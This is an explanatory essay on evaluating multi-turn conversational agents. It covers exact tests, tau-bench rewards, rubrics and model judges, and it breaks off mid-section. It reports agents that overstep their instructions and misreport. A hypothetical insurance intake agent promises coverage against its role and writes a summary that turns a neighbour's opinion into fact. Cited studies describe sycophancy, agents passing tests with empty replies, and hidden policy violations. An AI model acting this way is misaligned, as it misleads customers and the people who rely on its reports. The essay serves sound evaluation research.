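# Evaluating the judgment of multi-turn conversational agents: question quality, scope adherence and faithful summarising

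## Which qualities of a conversation need judgment to assess?

A conversational agent is a language model that holds a dialogue over several turns to complete a task, often using tools such as a customer database or a booking system. Companies deploy these agents to handle support requests, make sales and take first reports of insurance claims. Developers run an agent through test conversations and grade the results. Code can easily do some of the grading, such as checking whether a refund went through, but the rest requires a reader who can interpret what the agent said. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 250 sources on the subject and observes that an agent may answer every question correctly and still fail overall because its replies are confusing, inconsistent or inappropriate. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,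 from the AI company Anthropic, likewise says that evaluating a conversational agent includes evaluating the quality of the interaction.

A turn is one message from the user together with the agent's reply. The transcript is the full record of the conversation, including any calls the agent made to its tools. An exact test is a check that code can decide without interpretation, such as a string match, an assertion, or a comparison between the final state of a database and the expected one. A judgment quality is a property of the agent's conduct that has many acceptable forms, so somebody has to interpret the transcript to assess it. Evaluators usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score the conversation. The grader may be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades another model's conversation. Real customers are slow and expensive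 to recruit, so evaluators often replace them with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side.

Reliability is how far repeated gradings of the same conversation agree, and validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that gives full marks for "good questioning" to any agent with ten question marks in its transcript will give the same transcript the same score every time, but that score will have very little to do with good questioning.

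### An intake conversation that passes its tests

Suppose an insurer uses an intake agent for home claims. The agent questions the customer about the damage, opens a claim record and sends a summary to a human adjuster, who alone decides whether the policy covers the loss. It is instructed not to give the customer any view on coverage. The policy covers damage from pipes that burst suddenly but not from slow leaks, so the adjuster needs to know when the water started and what state the pipe was in.

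In turn 1, on Tuesday 15 September, a customer writes, "Hello, I need to report water damage in my kitchen. A pipe burst last weekend." The agent replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. I'll take the details and pass them to an adjuster. What is your policy number?" In turn 2, the customer answers, "It's HM-20418," and the agent asks, "Thank you. What did the water damage, and have you been able to shut it off?" In turn 3, the customer sends the important message, "The floor and two cupboards. I shut the water off on Sunday. My neighbour thinks the leak began in June." The agent replies, "Thank you, that helps. Do you have photographs of the damage?"

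In turn 4 the customer says, "Yes, I took some. Will the insurance pay for this? I can't afford a new floor." The agent answers, "I understand the worry. A burst pipe is a common claim, and you should be covered. Shall I send your report to the adjuster now?" The customer opens turn 5 with "Yes please. That's a relief." The agent then calls the tool that creates a claim record, attaches its summary, and replies, "Your claim is registered. An adjuster will contact you within two working days." The summary reads:

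> Policy number: HM-20418. Damage: kitchen floor and two cupboards. Cause: burst pipe. Notes: The leak began in June. The customer shut off the water on Sunday and has photographs.

The set-up is close to commercial practice. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Travelers had launched a voice agent for customers who call to file an auto damage claim. Insurance Journal's *OutSystems Introduces Agentic Claims Solution to Modernize Policyholder Experiences* (2026), a vendor's sponsored release, advertises an intake product that, as in this set-up, leaves coverage, liability and payment decisions to human adjusters.

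A developer could reasonably write three exact tests for the conversation above, using code to check that the database contains a new claim record, that the record holds the right policy number, and that the summary has its four required fields in the right order. The conversation passes all three. The customer is also content, so it would probably score well on a satisfaction survey.

The agent nonetheless serves the adjuster badly, and ultimately the customer too. It never asked who has inspected the pipe. The customer has given two incompatible accounts of when the trouble started, and a plumber who saw the pipe on Sunday might be able to say whether it had split or had been corroding for months. The agent also reassured the customer that "you should be covered", which its role forbids. It then wrote "the leak began in June" as a fact, although the customer had only passed on a neighbour's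 opinion, and left out the customer's own statement that the pipe burst last weekend. Under this policy, that error could cause the claim to be denied.

### Question quality, scope adherence and faithful summarising

The missing question is a fault of question quality, which is how well an agent's questions obtain what the person relying on the conversation needs, given what the user has already said. Asking for something the user has already supplied is also a fault of question quality. The remark about coverage is a fault of scope adherence. An agent's scope is the subjects, instructions and actions that its role allows, and adhering to it means staying within it for the whole conversation, even when the user pushes. The sentence about June makes the summary unfaithful. A faithful summary adds nothing to the conversation, distorts nothing in it, and keeps what its reader needs.

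Similar faults appear in test sets built for other purposes. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plants single flaws in conversations to test whether model judges notice them. The flaws include picking one reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking the user to clarify, violating a directive the user set several turns earlier, and inventing an answer that the source document does not support. They match the intake agent's faults only loosely, since nobody asked it an ambiguous question, for example. But Tang and colleagues chose flaws that a capable assistant might plausibly commit and that are hard to spot on the surface, and the intake agent's faults share both features.

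Each of the three qualities has many acceptable forms. The agent could have asked "Has a plumber looked at it?" or "Who has seen the pipe since Sunday?", or it could have requested the repair invoice, which would give the same information. When the customer asked about payment, the agent could have said that the adjuster decides, or explained when the decision would come, perhaps with a word of sympathy. A good summary might report both dates with their sources or state that the date is in dispute. A list of approved strings can't cover all of these. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models clarify incomplete scientific requests, uses a model judge with a rubric for each case instead of exact matching, because correct resolutions varied in wording and in the path of the dialogue.

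Experts can still agree on qualities that need judgment. Anthropic's engineers hold that in a good test case two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, and two experienced adjusters would very likely agree about the sentence on June. Scope is harder to judge. According to Claims Journal, the Travelers agent can supply relevant policy information and help customers "make an informed decision about filing a claim", which is close to giving an opinion on coverage. Experts also sometimes disagree. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from chat assistants and agreed poorly, because they gave different priority to safety, engagement and cultural context. In such cases whoever writes the rubric has to choose one view, and the score then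 measures adherence to that view.

The qualities also depend on earlier turns. Asking about an inspection is close to obligatory after the customer mentions the neighbour in turn 3, but would otherwise be an optional courtesy. Whether "the leak began in June" is a faithful line in the agent's summary depends on who said it, and how, two turns earlier.

The best experimental evidence for this dependence comes from Peart and colleagues, who studied a different quality, how models respond to signs of distress. With three mental health support workers, they wrote scenarios in which a user asks for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing a message to a friend or making a meal from leftovers, and lets slip five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user's messages were scripted, so every model received the same ones. In one version all five cues came in turn 21, and in the other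 they were spread over the conversation. Four of the six models met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the cues came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 68–97% and 59–87%, but they also did worse when the cues were spread out. Both versions contained the same information and were judged by the same standard, so a test that put all the cues in one message would have overstated how well all six models respond to them.

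Timing also matters, because an agent's failures may not show clearly in its first reply. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), the judge quotes the sentence that most clearly shows each failure. Only 6% of those sentences came from the first of the agent's five replies, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. For the most severe failures, the share was 1%. "You should be covered" fits this pattern because it comes in turn 4, right after the customer has mentioned money.

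A conversation can also go wrong even when every reply in it looks reasonable. Asking for photographs in turn 3 is sensible, because an adjuster will want them. But the agent left out questions it should have asked then or later, and a grader can't detect that omission from any single reply. The fault in "You should be covered" is detectable from that reply alone if the grader has the agent's instructions, but without them the reply reads as ordinary kindness.

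Developers also can't count on users to complain. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 50% for multi-turn conversations, presumably because people who stay have more chances to object. Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests again. The overall failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Failure to clarify the request declined less sharply. The annotating models marked 39.5% of the original replies as going ahead without clarification, compared with 21.7% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

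### One turn, the whole conversation, or the outcome

An evaluator has to decide what the grader will assess. To grade one turn, the evaluator cuts the transcript off after a user message and has the grader assess only the reply that follows. To grade a whole conversation, the evaluator provides the full transcript and asks for a verdict on the agent's conduct throughout. To grade the outcome, the evaluator checks the state of the world after the conversation ends. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

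Grading individual turns takes little effort and shows a developer exactly where something went wrong, but it can make an agent look better than it is. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sold matchmaking services to parents on a Chinese platform. They cut 21 successful human sales conversations at 50 points and compared the agent's next reply with the human consultant's. The agent won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12, and it scored higher than the humans on empathy. In full conversations, the same agent pressed for the sale far too early and kept pressing, sending about 25 messages at the closing stage compared with 4.5 for human consultants. This second comparison is rough because the researchers had preselected the human conversations. Still, the agent's weakness was in when and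 how often it pressed for the sale, and the 50 isolated replies showed little sign of that.

One remedy is to combine turn grades into a stricter score. *Mind the Goal* (2025) divides a conversation according to the user's goals and counts a goal as met only if all its turns are free of error. An agent that gets 95% of turns right, with errors falling independently, would complete only about 77% of five-turn goals. For the intake agent, this rule would help with the remark about coverage but probably not with the missing question, because a grader going turn by turn may find nothing to mark wrong. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses a larger unit. It splits each dialogue into three subtasks, applies a fixed check to each, and sends each one that passes to a model judge with its slice of the dialogue. This works well when the subtasks are self-contained. If the neighbour's remark fell in one slice and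 the summary in another, the judge could not compare them.

A strong argument for grading outcomes is that agents often find good approaches their designers did not foresee. Anthropic's engineers warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, and advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the steps it took. Even a check on the result can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution.

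But in a conversation, the user also receives everything the agent says on the way to the outcome. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined conversations that a widely used customer-service benchmark had scored as successes, and found that 27–78% of them, depending on the model and the domain, concealed violations such as misstating policy or ignoring a stated preference. GPT-5 judged the conversations and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact figures deserve some caution. It is still clear how such violations go unnoticed, because a database can be correct even when the customer has been misinformed. The intake agent's claim record likewise omits its statement that "you should be covered". Commercial measures share this limitation. OpenAI's headline result for the Travelers agent is a 90% customer completion rate for claims, and the customer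 with the burst pipe would count towards such a figure.

Faults in both conduct and outcome can require either exact tests or judgment to detect. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined conversations with a perfect outcome score and found that in 128 of 140 from a Claude model, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. This is a fault of conduct, but a few lines of code can detect it. The intake agent's summary is part of the outcome because it sits in the claim record, but to find the false sentence in it, a reader has to compare it with turn 3.

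## What do exact tests measure, and what do they miss?

Exact tests compare an agent's output with an answer the developer wrote in advance, so they work best when there is only one right answer.

### Matching strings and counting shared words

The simplest method is whole-string matching, which passes a text only if it is identical to a reference text. It suits a policy number but is useless for a question. Substring matching searches for the reference text anywhere in the reply. A developer could use it to check that the intake agent stays within scope, by failing any reply that contains "you should be covered". This would catch the remark in turn 4 but miss "we normally pay for this sort of thing". It would also wrongly fail "I can't tell you whether you should be covered", which is the answer the insurer wants. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building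 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn about such negations and about agents that pass a substring test by listing every possible answer.

Word-overlap scores give partial credit when a system's output matches only some of a reference text written by a person. Researchers borrowed these scores from machine translation and summarising. BLEU measures the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, and penalises short outputs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. It combines precision (the series as a share of the output) and recall (the series as a share of the reference) into one score between 0 and 1.

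Suppose the reference question for the intake agent is "Has a plumber looked at the pipe?" The question "Who has inspected it since Sunday?" shares one word with it and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.15. "Has a neighbour looked at the pipe?" gets 0.86, although the adjuster needs more than another neighbour's opinion. ROUGE-L can miss similar errors in summaries. If the reference is "The customer's neighbour thinks the leak began in June", the summary "The leak began in June" has perfect precision, because the whole sentence occurs in the reference. Its overall score is lower because it is short, but there is no penalty for presenting an opinion as a fact.

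*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reported that many of the scores then in common use did not correlate strongly with human judgement of dialogue. The likely reason, given in *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017), is that a message can have many valid replies with few or no phrases in common. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported worse results. The correlation with human ratings was −0.88 for one version of BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so higher overlap went with lower ratings. Those figures come from open-ended chat. The 2016 paper expected BLEU to do better in narrow domains where replies vary less, and BLEU might be adequate for a standard message such as "Your claim is registered."

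### Checking tool calls

Tool calls are easier to compare than sentences because they have a fixed format. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on services such as flights, hotels and restaurants. Its code first compares the names of the tools the agent called with those in a list of expected calls. For each expected call, it then finds the agent's most similar call to the same tool and compares the parameters, such as a date or a city. Finally, it runs the expected calls and checks whether the agent obtained identical outputs at some point in the conversation. A conversation passes only if every expected call, parameter and output is present, though extra calls don't prevent a pass.

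This standard is strict because one omission fails the whole conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 made 95% of the expected calls, but its estimated chance of passing a task three times out of three was 34%. A model judge gave its conversations an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness. It isn't clear which result better reflects how well the agent served users. An agent can sometimes help the user through calls that the developer didn't list, but the judge also scored leniently, giving nine of the twelve models more than 4.6.

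### Comparing final states: tau-bench

Another approach is to check the final result and ignore the steps the agent took to reach it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written tau-bench, is the best-known test of this kind. It is the customer-service benchmark whose successes Cao and colleagues re-examined. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has a database, tools that read or change it, and a written policy for the agent. The customer is played by a language model, which follows a task-specific instruction hidden from the agent and does not see the agent's tool calls.

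In one task the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both savings. The task's creators recorded the correct outcome in advance as a return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. They also recorded two amounts that the agent must mention, 54.04 and 41.64. When the customer ends the conversation, code checks whether the database is identical to the one that the correct return would have produced, and whether both amounts occur in the agent's messages. The reward is

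*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>,

where *r*<sub>action</sub> is the result of the database check and *r*<sub>output</sub> is the result of the search for the amounts. Each is 0 or 1, so the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it passes both.

The agent can ask questions in any order and look up anything, but the method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for tasks that the agent rarely or never solved. They also acknowledged that the agent might receive a reward of 1 without succeeding. For example, it might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

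The intake agent's claim record would be awkward to test this way because it contains a free-text summary. Comparing the whole record with a target would fail nearly every good summary, and checking only the policy number would pass the bad one. The insurer could add a field for whether the start date is in dispute, which code could check exactly. This would catch the error about June, but code still couldn't check whether the rest of the summary was fair.

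### Do users agree with the reward?

Researchers compared objective measures with users' opinions long before tau-bench. *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, models user satisfaction as a weighted combination of task success and dialogue costs, such as how often someone has to repeat something. Evaluators ask people to use a system and complete a survey, then fit the weights by linear regression. In the experiments described in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only task success and the number of repetitions were significant predictors of satisfaction. Tau-bench's reward includes no such costs, so a conversation in which a customer needs twenty turns to return a bottle gets the same score as one that takes three.

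*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared tau-bench's reward with the verdicts of real people. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, was mainly investigating how closely simulated users resemble human ones. It recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted as that customer with an agent running GPT-5.2, and then completed a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. A model judge screened out careless role-play. The survey asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the possible answers included partial success and a clearly explained refusal on policy grounds.

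Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with reward 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore no more likely to report success when the reward was 1 than when it was 0. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same in both groups.

These figures don't show that a reward of 0 is wrong 70.6% of the time. Participants could see some of the agent's tool activity but not the database, so they could easily miss a refund to the wrong card. They were also playing a role and had none of their own money at stake. A participant who improvised a detail, such as which card to use, could have caused a reward of 0 even if the agent did what they asked.

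Some of the tasks were also faulty. Zhu and colleagues had already audited this version of tau-bench and found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that sends only empty replies passes all of these, because the correct final state is an unchanged database. This agent scored higher on the airline tasks than one running GPT-4o.

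On impossible tasks, the reward also conflicts with what the customer wants. An agent that correctly refuses a ticket change gets a reward of 1, but the customer doesn't get the change. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 81% of the conversations that participants marked as refused on policy grounds had a reward of 1, so some of the 33% may be cases where the agent acted correctly. An agent can also break the policy to please the customer and get a reward of 0.

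When the reward and the user disagree about whether a conversation succeeded, somebody has to read the transcript alongside the policy and the database to settle it. Neither is the final authority, because the reward depends on what the task's creators thought the right outcome was, and the user judges by what they wanted and could see.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts do roughly this for 112 tasks from tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. The experts disagreed with the official result in 11 cases, or about 10%. The comparison with the Carnegie Mellon study is loose, because the benchmark version and the agent differed and the customers were simulated. Vaghasiya and colleagues are also promoting their own benchmark, and one of their "retail" examples is about flights. Even so, the audit suggests that much of the disagreement between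 users and the reward comes from what users can't see or aren't entitled to, rather than from errors in the reward.

### False failures and false passes

Eight of those 11 errors were false failures, in which the test fails a conversation that achieved the right result. In one, a customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test required the string "1628", a total that included the reservations being cancelled. The test failed the conversation even though the agent had made every expected tool call and left the database in the correct state.

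The other three were false passes, in which the test passes a conversation that should fail. One customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either one. The agent passed because the database was expected to stay unchanged. An agent can also reach the right database state by guessing, or by doing something it had no permission to do.

An ambiguous task can produce both kinds of error. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated a revised version of tau-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. Sometimes the customer's instruction didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the one in the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its attempts at six faulty airline tasks in English, and 78% after the researchers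 had repaired and translated them. These figures come from only 18 attempts in each language, but translation is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model's score on the other airline tasks fell from 95% in English to 85% in Japanese.

False passes matter for comparing models because some models benefit from them more than others. In the shop tasks that Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61% on the official reward. When they counted only successes without violations, Kimi-K2-Thinking led 27% to 16%. They also read all 131 airline successes that their model judge had flagged, and confirmed about 94–95% of the flags.

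Even a sound test can give a wrong score if the code around it is wrong. Tau-bench treated empty replies as technical errors and left an attempt out of the average if they persisted. As a result, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted its empty replies as failures. The strongest models' scores changed little. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a different bug, in which a reward function resets the database to work out the correct answer and never restores it. The first reward is right, but any program that grades the database afterwards is using the wrong state.

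### What exact tests do better than a judge

Exact tests are very cheap. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.38 per shop task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, but comparing two databases needs no model. A developer can therefore rerun the tests on saved conversations as often as needed.

They are also repeatable. The same transcript and database always get the same result, unless the code has a bug like the one above, so any variation between runs must come from the conversations. Yao and colleagues use this to measure an agent's consistency. Their measure, pass^*k*, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

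pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 54%. In the original study, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Newer models do better on single attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 81% with the corrected scoring.

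An inconsistent grader would make it hard to tell how much of such a drop came from the agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on another benchmark, which uses a model judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent's conduct and the judge's criteria varied between runs, so the scores can't show how much each contributed to the spread.

Exact tests give a definite result for what they check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends tau-bench partly because comparing databases gives an unambiguous criterion of success. A model judge that sees only the messages might accept "Your claim is registered" as true when the database holds no claim.

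It therefore makes sense to run the exact tests first and use a judge for what remains. The benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose works this way, and its judge can't overrule a failed exact test. It agreed with expert reviewers on 401 of 420 results and was stricter on the other 19. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran this evaluation themselves, on their own tasks, so it is only modest evidence for the design. For the intake agent, the developer's three exact tests would come first, and the transcript and summary would then go to a grader that can interpret them.

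## How do rubrics and model judges turn a conversation into a score?

To score a conversation with a model judge, an evaluator writes the criteria, chooses what the judge will see, collects a verdict on each criterion, and combines the verdicts into a number.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the method, had GPT models rate news summaries and chat replies on one quality at a time. To grade a summary's coherence, the model first received a short definition of coherence and wrote its own evaluation steps: find the article's main points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and rate it from 1 to 5. The model then received the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and filled in a form whose only field was the rating.

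Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, applied model judges to short conversations. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite the previous answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 either scored each answer out of ten or chose the better of two. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. The insurer couldn't tell from such a measure whether the intake agent had asked too little or promised too much. Later systems mostly score criteria separately.

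### General and case-specific criteria

A general criterion can apply to any conversation of a certain kind, while a case-specific one is written for a single test case. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) gives a medical example in which a general rubric might require all relevant clinical facts, and a case-specific one might require guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg. For the intake agent, the general criterion could be "The agent collects all relevant information", and the specific one "The agent tries to find out who has inspected the pipe". With the general criterion, the judge has to infer that an inspection matters, while the specific one gives it the adjuster's knowledge in advance.

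Specific criteria seem to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model judges distinguished good responses from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for each request than with coarser rubrics or none. However, somebody has to write a new rubric for every case.

*RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate approach, with criteria specific to one domain. The researchers collected 100 conversations in which C# programmers had asked an assistant for help with an error, and labelled each one good or bad. GPT-4 read half of them, listed reasons why each had gone well or badly, and rewrote the reasons as statements, such as "the assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps without adding anything new". An algorithm then selected ten positive and ten negative statements that together separated the good conversations from the bad. To score a new conversation, GPT-4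 rates how far it agrees with each statement. The score is the total for the positive statements minus the total for the negative ones.

In the other 50 conversations, the good ones scored an average of 27.4 points higher than the bad ones with the new list, on a scale from −100 to 100. With a general list developed for Microsoft's Bing assistant, the gap was only 11.0 points. The new list was only slightly more accurate, classifying 76% of the conversations correctly compared with 70% for the Bing list, a difference of three conversations. The Bing list also reached 76% after an engineer replaced seven of its statements by hand.

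One positive statement in the debugging list was that the user thanks the assistant, which is reasonable evidence when a programmer has just tried a fix. In the intake conversation, however, the customer says "That's a relief" in response to the promise about coverage, so a similar criterion would reward the agent for breaking its instructions.

### Who writes the criteria?

The person who relies on the conversation usually knows best what it should contain. For the intake agent, that person is the adjuster. A developer who has never handled a claim might not see why a plumber's visit matters. Medical benchmarks have used experts on a large scale. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 multi-turn conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which 262 physicians validated.

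Gong and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, used models to draft the criteria and experts to check them. Their benchmark has 5,200 invented patients and over 60,000 criteria, which cover what a competent doctor must ask each patient. A model drafts the criteria for each case from clinical guidelines. A second model scores the drafts, and a further check confirms, for example, that they cover the warning signs of serious illness. Drafts that fail are revised. Three experts then vote on each criterion, and it stays if at least two vote to keep it. This process implies more than 180,000 expert votes. The best of the four models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met only about 52% of the criteria for its patients.

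Having a model write the whole rubric would be much cheaper, but it is hard to tell whether such a rubric is any good. *Interventional Transfer* tests this by having a model write a rubric and then revising a set of responses until they pass it. If the rubric captures what experts care about, the revised responses should also score higher on the experts' own rubric. For rubrics from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the improvement was zero, even though those rubrics overlapped moderately with the experts' in meaning and their scores correlated with the experts' scores. This is probably because good responses tend to be good in many ways at once, so a rubric's scores can correlate with quality even if the rubric doesn't identify what produces it. The result is for one model, and others may do better. *RubricRAG* improved generated rubrics by showing the model rubrics for similar requests, but they were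 still worse than human ones.

### Specific wording and what it leaves out

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells its rubric-writing model to put one requirement in each criterion, draw a clear line between pass and fail, and avoid vague words such as "good" or "high-quality". The criterion "The summary is accurate and complete" breaks all three rules. A judge could mark it met because the policy number is right, or unmet because the date of the burst is missing.

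Even a criterion that looks precise can be read in two ways. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. All nine had a criterion that forbade hashtags in the output. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which searched for the "#" symbol and so matched only the second participant's intention.

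A criterion's wording may also affect the verdict regardless of the conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests for this by training a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and reports that rubrics do contain patterns that predict the verdict. Some of this predictability is harmless. For example, many answers will fail a criterion that requires a particular class of drug and the correct starting dose, simply because it is demanding.

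A criterion can also be too precise. "The agent asks whether a plumber has seen the pipe" is easy to apply, but an agent that asked for the repair invoice instead would fail. A better criterion names the information the agent should seek.

The more serious risk is that a list of specific criteria leaves something out. Suppose the intake agent told the customer to throw away the damaged cupboards before the adjuster had seen them. A rubric about inspections, dates and coverage would not penalise this, although it could ruin the claim. A general criterion, such as "The agent does nothing else that could harm the claim", would allow the judge to penalise it, but verdicts on general criteria are less consistent. It makes sense to use specific criteria for the foreseeable faults and one or two general ones for the rest, and to have a person read whatever the general ones flag.

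### Graders revise their criteria as they grade

An evaluator can't foresee every fault, and may not know their own standards until they have read some output. Shankar and colleagues gave nine participants 100 outputs and a tool that suggested criteria and asked them to rate a sample thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

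Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people cannot completely settle the criteria before grading any output. The study was small and the outputs were short lists of names. But conversations have more ways to go wrong, so drift is presumably at least as common there. An adjuster might not think to require a source for each date until they saw a summary like the intake agent's.

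Drift makes early and late grades inconsistent. One participant gave bad grades to some outputs they didn't believe were bad, just to match earlier grades. Revising the rubric also lets evaluators fit it, perhaps unintentionally, to the agent they prefer. A sensible precaution is to revise the rubric on a trial batch, regrade the whole batch, and then freeze the rubric before scoring new conversations.

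*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automated the revision of scoring criteria. People wrote six broad criteria, and a model judge rated simulated conversations against them from 1 to 5. Another model grouped the judge's explanations into recurring patterns and rewrote the criteria to reflect them. In one conversation, the user asked for results in a table, and the agent complied at first but later went back to prose. The original criterion covered formatting in general, and the revised version also required the agent to keep to a format the user had requested.

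Over three rounds, the standard deviation of the tested models' average scores rose from 0.062 to 0.194, and the judge's ratings moved closer to those of human annotators. The wider spread can't be credited to the rubric alone, because the simulated conversations also changed between rounds to target the weaknesses found so far. The annotators also used the revised criteria, so their closer agreement with the judge suggests that the criteria had become clearer, but it doesn't show that they covered what users care about.

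### What the judge sees and returns

Zheng and colleagues first graded the two turns of each conversation in separate prompts, but the judge had trouble locating the agent's earlier reply. Showing the complete conversation in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. For the intake agent, the judge also needs the agent's instructions and the tool call containing its summary.

Showing the judge too little can distort the results. The judge of task success in *ToolTurns* sees tool results only for the current request, so it may penalise an agent for correctly reusing something it looked up earlier. All nine agents had lower success rates on both follow-up requests than on the first, with drops of 2 to 16 percentage points by the second follow-up. The judge's restricted view may explain some of this decline, but nobody has measured how much.

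An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 when they had it solve each problem separately first and then gave it its own solution as the reference. For a conversation, the reference could be a list of facts that the simulated customer knows, for example that a plumber came on Sunday and found a split pipe. The evaluator then needs to tell the judge which of these facts the customer disclosed, or the judge may mark the summary down for omitting something the customer never told the agent.

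Systems differ in how many criteria they give the judge in each call. *Prosa* (2026), which grades replies to real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, sends all the criteria for a reply together because this is cheaper. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, uses a separate call for each criterion so that a good impression on one is less likely to influence the judgment on another. Grading one conversation on eight criteria with a panel of three judges then takes 24 calls.

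The judge in *CoReflect* first writes notes on each of the agent's turns, then uses them to identify strengths and weaknesses across the conversation, and only then gives ratings with reasons. For the intake conversation, the judge might note that the customer passed on a neighbour's opinion in turn 3, and that the agent wrote it down as a fact in turn 5. With both notes to refer to, the judge is more likely to connect the two turns than if it gave a rating straight after reading the transcript.

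Autorubric requires the judge to give a short explanation with every verdict, citing evidence. This lets a person check the verdict quickly, although Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may write the explanation to justify a verdict it has already reached. When the agent fails to ask a necessary question, the judge has no question to quote, but it can cite the message that made the question necessary, which here is the neighbour's remark.

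Autorubric's judge may also mark a criterion as impossible to assess. The evaluator then has to decide whether to leave that criterion out of the score, count it as zero or give partial credit. Leaving it out can inflate a bad agent's score, as in the intake example below.

### Yes or no, a scale, or a comparison

The judge can answer each criterion with yes or no, rate it on a scale, or compare two conversations.

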